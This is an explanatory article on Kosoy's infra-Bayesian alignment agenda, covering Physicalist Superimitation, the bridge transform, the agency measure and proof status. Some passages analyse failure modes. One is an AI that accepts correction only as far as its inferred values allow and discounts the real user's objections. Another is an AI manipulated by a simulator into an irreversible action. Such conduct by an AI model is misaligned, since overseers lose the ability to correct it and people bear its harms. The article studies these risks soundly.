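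A rich prior nearly always includes some hypothesis under which the next new action is a disaster, so, according to the agenda, the agent can at best discover safe actions approximately. The agent could sometimes take a risk, but guaranteeing that it takes the right risks is likely to be computationally intractable. The agenda includes a weaker requirement that might be feasible. Once the agent's beliefs are close to a prior under which it could discover safe actions step by step, its performance from then on should have a lower bound.

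## How would an infra-Bayesian agent work out whose values to serve?

The methods so far assume that the designer has specified whose behaviour the learner should study and which signals count as that person's choices. Physicalist Superimitation, a protocol that Kosoy proposes in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, is meant to let an AI find its user, infer what the user wants and act on it. Kosoy describes the protocol only informally, and nobody has proved that an AI built this way would serve its user. She called an earlier version PreDCA and has since renamed Physicalist Superimitation to Computational Superimitation.

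It is hard to specify to an AI whose values it should learn. If a designer attaches sensors to someone's muscles and has an AI learn what the person wants from their movements, the AI might instead learn to serve whatever drives the sensors, because the data would be the same in either case. It is also unclear where the person begins, since muscle contractions, signals at the surface of the brain and inner speech are all possible boundaries. Finally, sensors record only what the person did, whereas Kosoy's method for inferring goals needs their whole policy, including what they would do in situations that never arise.

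Kosoy treats the user as a program that the universe runs. A program determines a response to every possible input, and attaching sensors to it doesn't change which program it is. The AI needs a way to tell which programs a universe runs and which of them are agents.

### Which programs does a universe run?

In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel start from a flaw in the usual "cartesian" picture of an agent, in which the agent and its environment are separate and exchange actions and observations. The agent doesn't appear in the laws of physics, so each hypothesis also needs "bridge rules" that translate physical states into observations, such as the pixel values of a camera. They say these rules probably take more bits to describe than the laws themselves.

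Bridge rules also give the agent's own viewpoint a strange importance. The event "all the pixels turn black" is simple to describe in pixels. If the description takes 20 bits, a hypothesis in which physics changes whenever this happens is only about 20 bits longer than the ordinary one. A simplicity prior gives it about a millionth of the ordinary hypothesis's weight, and no observation can count against it until the camera goes dark. An agent with this prior therefore has some reason to worry that covering its camera will change the laws of physics.

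A physicalist hypothesis describes the outputs of programs and the physical state of the universe together, without bridge rules. The agent is uncertain about the outputs because it can't run every program. If Γ contains every way the outputs might turn out and Φ contains the possible physical states, the hypothesis is a set of distributions over pairs from Γ and Φ, much like a credal set. Φ can differ between hypotheses, so one might describe particles and another quantum fields.

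For example, suppose a universe contains a single lamp, and a program tests whether a 300-digit number is prime. The agent assigns no probabilities to the answer. Under a "wired" hypothesis, the lamp is on if the number is prime and off otherwise. Under an "unwired" hypothesis, the lamp is off whatever the answer is.

| Answer | Lamp | Wired | Unwired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | On | Possible | Impossible |
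| Yes | Off | Impossible | Possible |
| No | On | Impossible | Impossible |
| No | Off | Possible | Possible |

Intuitively, the wired universe runs the program and the unwired one doesn't have to. The bridge transform makes this precise by extending each hypothesis to triples (γ, α, φ). Here γ is the actual answer, φ is the state of the lamp, and α is a set of answers, including γ, that the physical facts don't distinguish. If α contains only γ, the facts determine the answer, so the universe runs the program. If α is {yes, no}, the universe doesn't run it.

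The transform allows every belief about these triples that passes a test. If we replace the answer with any other member of α and leave the lamp alone, the result must still be possible under the original hypothesis. Suppose the answer is yes and the lamp is on. In the wired universe, α can't include "no", because changing the answer to no would leave the lamp on when it should be off. That leaves only "yes" in α, which means the universe runs the program. In the unwired universe, the lamp is off and either answer is possible, so α can be {yes, no}. A lamp that was always on would match the answer yes by coincidence, but the transform would still allow {yes, no}, because the lamp would also be on if the answer were no.

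The test depends on Knightian uncertainty. Suppose the unwired hypothesis gave each answer a probability of 1/2. Changing every no to a yes would raise the probability of yes to 1, which contradicts the hypothesis, so the test would imply that the universe runs the program even though nothing in it depends on the answer. With ordinary probabilities, nearly every universe would seem to run nearly every program.

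One of the programs is the agent's own source code, which takes a history of observations and actions and returns the next action. If a universe runs this program on a history, it contains an agent with that history, so the agent can locate itself without a bridge rule. To evaluate a policy, the agent supposes that its program follows the policy, but only on histories that the universe really runs. Otherwise the agent would be responsible for copies of itself with fake memories, and Kosoy and Appel argue that an agent can't learn unless it trusts its memory.

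The agent's values also depend on which programs the universe runs. An agent that wants diamonds would value running simulations of the physics that defines a diamond, and it could keep this goal even if it came to describe the universe in terms of quantum fields. This is one way to give an agent goals that depend on things it never observes, but it requires a contentious view of existence. Marcus Ogren's *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) explains that, under the theory, something exists if the universe runs a particular computation anywhere, in any way. Someone who thinks that even a perfect simulation of a forest is not a forest would reject this.

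### From all programs to one user

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* lists the steps of the protocol:

1. For each hypothesis in its prior, the AI identifies all the agents among the programs that the universe runs.
2. It identifies the user among these agents. If there is no user, or more than one, it discards the hypothesis.
3. It infers the user's utility function.
4. It chooses the policy with the highest expected utility over the remaining hypotheses, using each hypothesis's own version of the user.

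In PreDCA, the AI looks for its precursors. An agent is a precursor if it could have followed some policy under which the AI's program would never have run. An engineer who could have refused to switch the AI on is a precursor, but a robot that the AI builds later is not. The engineer's grandparents are precursors too, so the AI needs another criterion to single out the user.

Kosoy suggests that the AI identify its user through causal links between programs, which exist when one program's output affects whether the universe runs another or what input the other receives. Suppose the AI starts up in a room with the user. The user can see everything the AI outputs, and the AI can see much of what the user does. Early in the AI's history, no other agent has such a short causal loop with it. The AI can also work out when it began to influence the user, and it infers the user's values only from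 the time before that, so it can't make its task easier by changing what the user wants.

The rule for discarding hypotheses could cause trouble if a second person is in the room. The true hypothesis might then contain two equally good candidates, so the AI would discard it and keep only false hypotheses. The rule would then have caused the misspecification that infra-Bayesianism was meant to avoid. Kosoy warns that designers would have to make sure the room contains no other agents. She leaves the extension to groups as an exercise, and speculates that the AI might itself help everyone who could affect its creation to cooperate.

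### Measuring how far a program is an agent

To decide which programs are agents, Kosoy uses the algorithmic descriptive agency measure. It extends her rule for scoring possible goals, described earlier, by also searching over the agent's possible beliefs:

g(π) = sup over U, M of [ min K(π′) − K(U, M) ],

where the minimum is over every policy π′ that satisfies E(U; π′, ζ_M) ≥ E(U; π, ζ_M).

U is a computable utility function that gives every complete history a value between 0 and 1. M is a universal Turing machine, which works like a choice of programming language, and ζ_M is the simplicity prior for that language. E(U; π, ζ_M) is the expected utility of the policy π under that prior. K(π′) is the length of the shortest program for π′, and K(U, M) is the length of the shortest joint description of the goal and the language. The formula thus selects a goal and a set of beliefs that are simple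 to describe, but under which it is hard to do as well as π.

Kosoy lists several easily proved properties of the score. AIXI has an infinite score, because no program can match it. A computable policy scores at most about K(π), so the score is roughly the number of bits in the policy's description that contribute to its agency. Changing the reference language for measuring K shifts the score by no more than a constant.

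Simple devices score low. If a thermostat's policy takes 60 bits to describe and its goal and beliefs take 50, that interpretation scores at most 10. The protocol therefore needs a threshold. If the threshold is too low, the AI may mistake other things in the room for the user, but if it is too high, the AI may not recognize the user as an agent and will then discard the true hypothesis.

The AI then looks for the user's goals among those with the highest scores. Like Kosoy's reply to Armstrong and Mindermann, this step assumes that the user's behaviour serves their goals well.

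### Acting on the inferred values

Under Kosoy's formal criterion, an AI is aligned if it approximately maximizes the user's expected utility according to the user's own beliefs. The criterion uses the user's beliefs rather than more accurate ones because a user who is deciding whether to run the AI can judge it only by what they believe now. The AI can still do better than the user because it can gather more evidence and has more computing power.

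When the AI averages utilities across hypotheses, its choice can depend on the scale of each hypothesis's utilities, which the user's behaviour does not determine. Kosoy does not discuss this problem. Suppose two hypotheses remain. Under the first, with weight 0.6, the user values option A at 1 and option B at 0.8. Under the second, with weight 0.4, the user values A at 0 and B at 1. The expected utility of A is 0.6 and that of B is 0.48 + 0.4 = 0.88, so the AI picks B. If every utility under the second hypothesis were divided by 10, that hypothesis would predict the same behaviour from the user, but the expected utility of B would fall to 0.48 + 0.04 = 0.52, and the AI would pick A.

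The agency measure hardly helps to choose between these versions, because dividing a utility function by 10 adds only a few bits to its description. Kosoy proposes an optional final step in which the possible users, each with their own beliefs and utility function, reach a Nash bargain, which is the policy that maximizes the product of everyone's gains over a fallback policy. Rescaling one person's utilities doesn't change which policy maximizes that product. But the fallback is the policy that the AI chose in step 4, so the scale can still affect the result.

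A mistake about the user or their values could also be hard to correct. Kosoy notes that her criterion formalizes alignment but not corrigibility, which means allowing people to correct or shut down a system. She considers corrigibility an unnatural concept and is fairly pessimistic about approaches based on it, though she thinks weak versions may be feasible. An AI that was sure it knew the user's values would accept corrections only as far as those values required. If it had identified the wrong person as the user, it would give little weight to the real user's objections.

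### Why the original theory couldn't avoid bad computations

The original bridge transform had a serious defect. Its test limits how large α can be, but always allows a smaller set. In the unwired universe, α can be {yes, no}, but it can also contain only the actual answer. The agent can therefore never rule out that the universe runs the program, and Murphy can exploit this.

Suppose an AI can switch on a machine that runs a detailed simulation of a person in pain. The AI's utility is 0 if the universe runs the simulation and 1 otherwise. Switching the machine on gives 0. If the AI leaves it off, Murphy can choose the possibility that the universe runs the simulation anyway. The worst case is then also 0, so the AI has no reason to leave the machine off.

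A simulation of a happy person, with the utilities reversed, causes no such problem, because switching the machine on guarantees a utility of 1 and leaving it off guarantees only 0. So the agent could act on a wish for the universe to run a program, but not on a wish for it not to run one. The monotonicity principle therefore required that an agent never prefer a universe that runs fewer programs. Human preferences clearly violate this principle. In a review of *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* a year after its publication, Kosoy called this the strongest objection to the theory.

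At that time, every solution Kosoy knew of required accepting something strange. One option was to treat the user as a cartesian agent and translate their values into physicalist ones. The AI would then ignore the user's wishes that certain programs not run. She thought this might not matter much, because the AI would have no strong incentive to run those programs.

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* removes the monotonicity requirement with new definitions. Roughly, the revised transform excludes possibilities in which the universe runs more programs than the hypothesis requires. In the example, leaving the machine off is now worth 1, so the AI leaves it off. Kosoy had considered monotonicity by far the biggest problem with the framework and with the alignment protocol. A later note in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes the solution as "seemingly satisfactory". The agenda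 leaves open the separate question of whether people are better modelled as physicalist or cartesian agents.

### Hypotheses planted by hostile simulators

Kosoy and Appel also developed physicalism to deal with an unusual form of manipulation. They imagine an AI called Kappa and a superintelligent agent called Mu, which lives in a hypothetical universe and wants to influence ours. Mu runs simulations of Kappa's surroundings. If Kappa is a cartesian agent, it has to consider that it might be inside one.

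Mu can design the simulation so that its bridge rules are short. If this makes the simulation hypothesis 50 bits shorter overall than the truth, a simplicity prior favours it by 2^50, or about 10^15 to 1. Kappa can't use evidence to rule the hypothesis out in time, because the simulation matches the real world until a moment that Mu chooses. At that moment, Kappa expects the wrong thing and takes an irreversible action that benefits Mu. Mu doesn't have to exist for this to happen, as long as Kappa takes the hypothesis seriously and can predict in some detail what Mu would want.

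A grain of truth doesn't protect Kappa. With odds of 10^15 to 1 against the truth, the bound on its total excess surprise is about 35 nats. A single confident mistake can fit within this bound, and Mu needs only one irreversible mistake.

PreDCA's direct defence was to have the AI classify its precursors under each hypothesis and discard any hypothesis in which one of them was malign. But Kosoy had no concrete plan for building a good enough classifier. In *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*, she also mentions an "atheist prior" that would exclude simulation hypotheses from the start. Designing one would require knowing what kinds of simulators other universes might contain, and she thinks it might be very difficult in practice.

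Under physicalism, hypotheses no longer have bridge rules, so Mu loses the advantage it gets from short ones. A simulation hypothesis might still have a high weight for other reasons. Kosoy's current defence is therefore a conjecture that two physicalist agents in the same universe will reach similar beliefs if they start with similar priors and share most of their evidence.

Her argument uses two agents, Alice and Bob, who observe each other closely. Anyone who simulates Alice's experience in detail must also simulate Bob, because Alice would notice if he were missing. On the computationalist view, Bob exists wherever his program runs, so he has as much reason as Alice to believe he is in the simulation. If Alice is the AI and Bob is the user, the AI should come to believe it is in a simulation only if the user would as well.

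This argument has several gaps. A simulator might include only a crude copy of the user, good enough to fool the AI but not detailed enough to run the user's program. Kosoy replies that the AI could also accept crude copies as users. The argument also assumes that the user is a physicalist agent whose prior resembles the AI's. A difference between their priors wouldn't matter in the long run in a learnable setting, but Kosoy acknowledges that the real world contains traps, where it does matter. The conjecture is informal, partly because infra-Bayesian physicalism has no real update rule, so it is unclear what an agent's later beliefs are.

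Kosoy nevertheless considers this a major advantage of the protocol. She knows of no other proposal with an account of robust inner alignment, which here means that the AI's learning process doesn't settle on a hypothesis that contains a hostile agent.

### People who are not ideal agents

Superimitation means pursuing another agent's goals significantly better than that agent does. According to the agenda, an AI can presumably infer the agent's utility function almost perfectly only if the agent's agency score is extremely high, but such an agent already pursues its goals almost perfectly, so the AI could improve little. If the score is lower, there is more to improve, but errors in the inferred goal could cancel the gains.

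The AI therefore needs an advantage over the user that doesn't depend on the user being close to ideal. It could have extra sensors or more available actions, though Kosoy finds this disappointing because she wants the AI to think better as well. She prefers to give it faster hardware, or hardware that can run programs the user can't. This would make the AI more capable, but wouldn't reduce errors in inferring goals from imperfect behaviour.

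Some critics object that people have no utility functions. Kosoy replies that calling an AI "aligned" or "safe" presupposes that we have fairly well-defined values, and that choosing between AI designs presupposes that we act on them. She compares a person's utility function to the sun's centre of mass, which is a useful idea even though nobody can say exactly which particles belong to the sun. She would extend the model to treat a person as several agents, or as one whose preferences change over time, only after the simple version is well understood and clearly inadequate.

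This is a reasonable defence of modelling people as having values. But while physicists can show that uncertainty about the sun's edge barely affects their estimate of its centre of mass, there is no comparable result for human goals. A person's highest-scoring goals might differ only in unimportant details, or they might recommend quite different actions. Nobody has calculated these scores for any real person.

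### A specification that no computer can carry out

The agency measure isn't computable, because no program can find the length of the shortest program for an arbitrary policy. Neither is the simplicity prior ζ_M. The bridge transform is computable for a finite problem, but the problem grows very quickly. Ten programs that each output yes or no have 1,024 possible combinations of outputs. The set α can be any nonempty set of these combinations, so there are about 10^308 possibilities for α.

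The agency measure also ignores running time, which affects its scores. Suppose a program searches through plans by brute force for far longer than the age of the universe. If the search procedure takes 500 bits to describe and the goal takes 100, the whole program takes about 600. Its score for that goal can't exceed 500, however well it pursues the goal. Kosoy expects to replace K with a complexity measure that accounts for computing resources.

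Researchers can compute other measures of this kind in more limited settings. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines one for causal models and Markov decision processes, the standard model of decisions made across a series of states, and gives algorithms for calculating it. It can measure how far behaviour is directed at a known utility function or at some member of a chosen class of utility functions. But if a designer chooses the class, it may again leave out the person's real goals.

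Kosoy stresses that her protocol specifies what the AI should optimize, not the algorithm for doing so. A feasible algorithm might approximate the specification, much as some learning algorithms come close to Bayes-optimal behaviour on small problems without tracking every hypothesis. Nobody knows yet what that algorithm would be. Her plan is to move from the present informal model to a rigorous toy model with unrealistic assumptions, then to a more realistic model, and finally to an implementation.

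### Which steps have theorems

| Part of the protocol | How far it is defined | What researchers have proved |
|---|---|---|
| Which programs a universe runs | Formally, by the bridge transform | Basic mathematical properties, mainly for finite sets |
| Which programs are agents | Formally, by the agency measure | A few simple properties |
| Who the user is | Informally, by causal links to the AI | Nothing |
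| What the user wants | Formally, as the highest-scoring goals if the user's prior is known | No general uniqueness result; the first conjecture, about AIXI, is false as stated |
| Whether the AI's beliefs will match the user's | Informally, by the agreement conjecture | Nothing |
| Acting on the result | Informally, as a quantity to maximize | No regret bound |

No one has proved a regret bound for the protocol as a whole. Kosoy and Appel wrote in their original post that they had established only the basic mathematics of physicalism and had not yet used it to prove improved regret bounds. The later bounds for robust bandits and robust reinforcement learning assume that the agent is separate from its environment (the cartesian picture) and that the reward is known. A bound for the protocol would have to cover an AI that is uncertain about its own place in the universe, who its user is and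 what that user wants.

Kosoy gives the protocol second priority until the underlying theory of agents is much more advanced. The protocol isn't the main reason for her research, and she expects the theory to be useful for analysing other alignment proposals too. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, an unsuccessful funding proposal for her research group, she calls Physicalist Superimitation one candidate approach.
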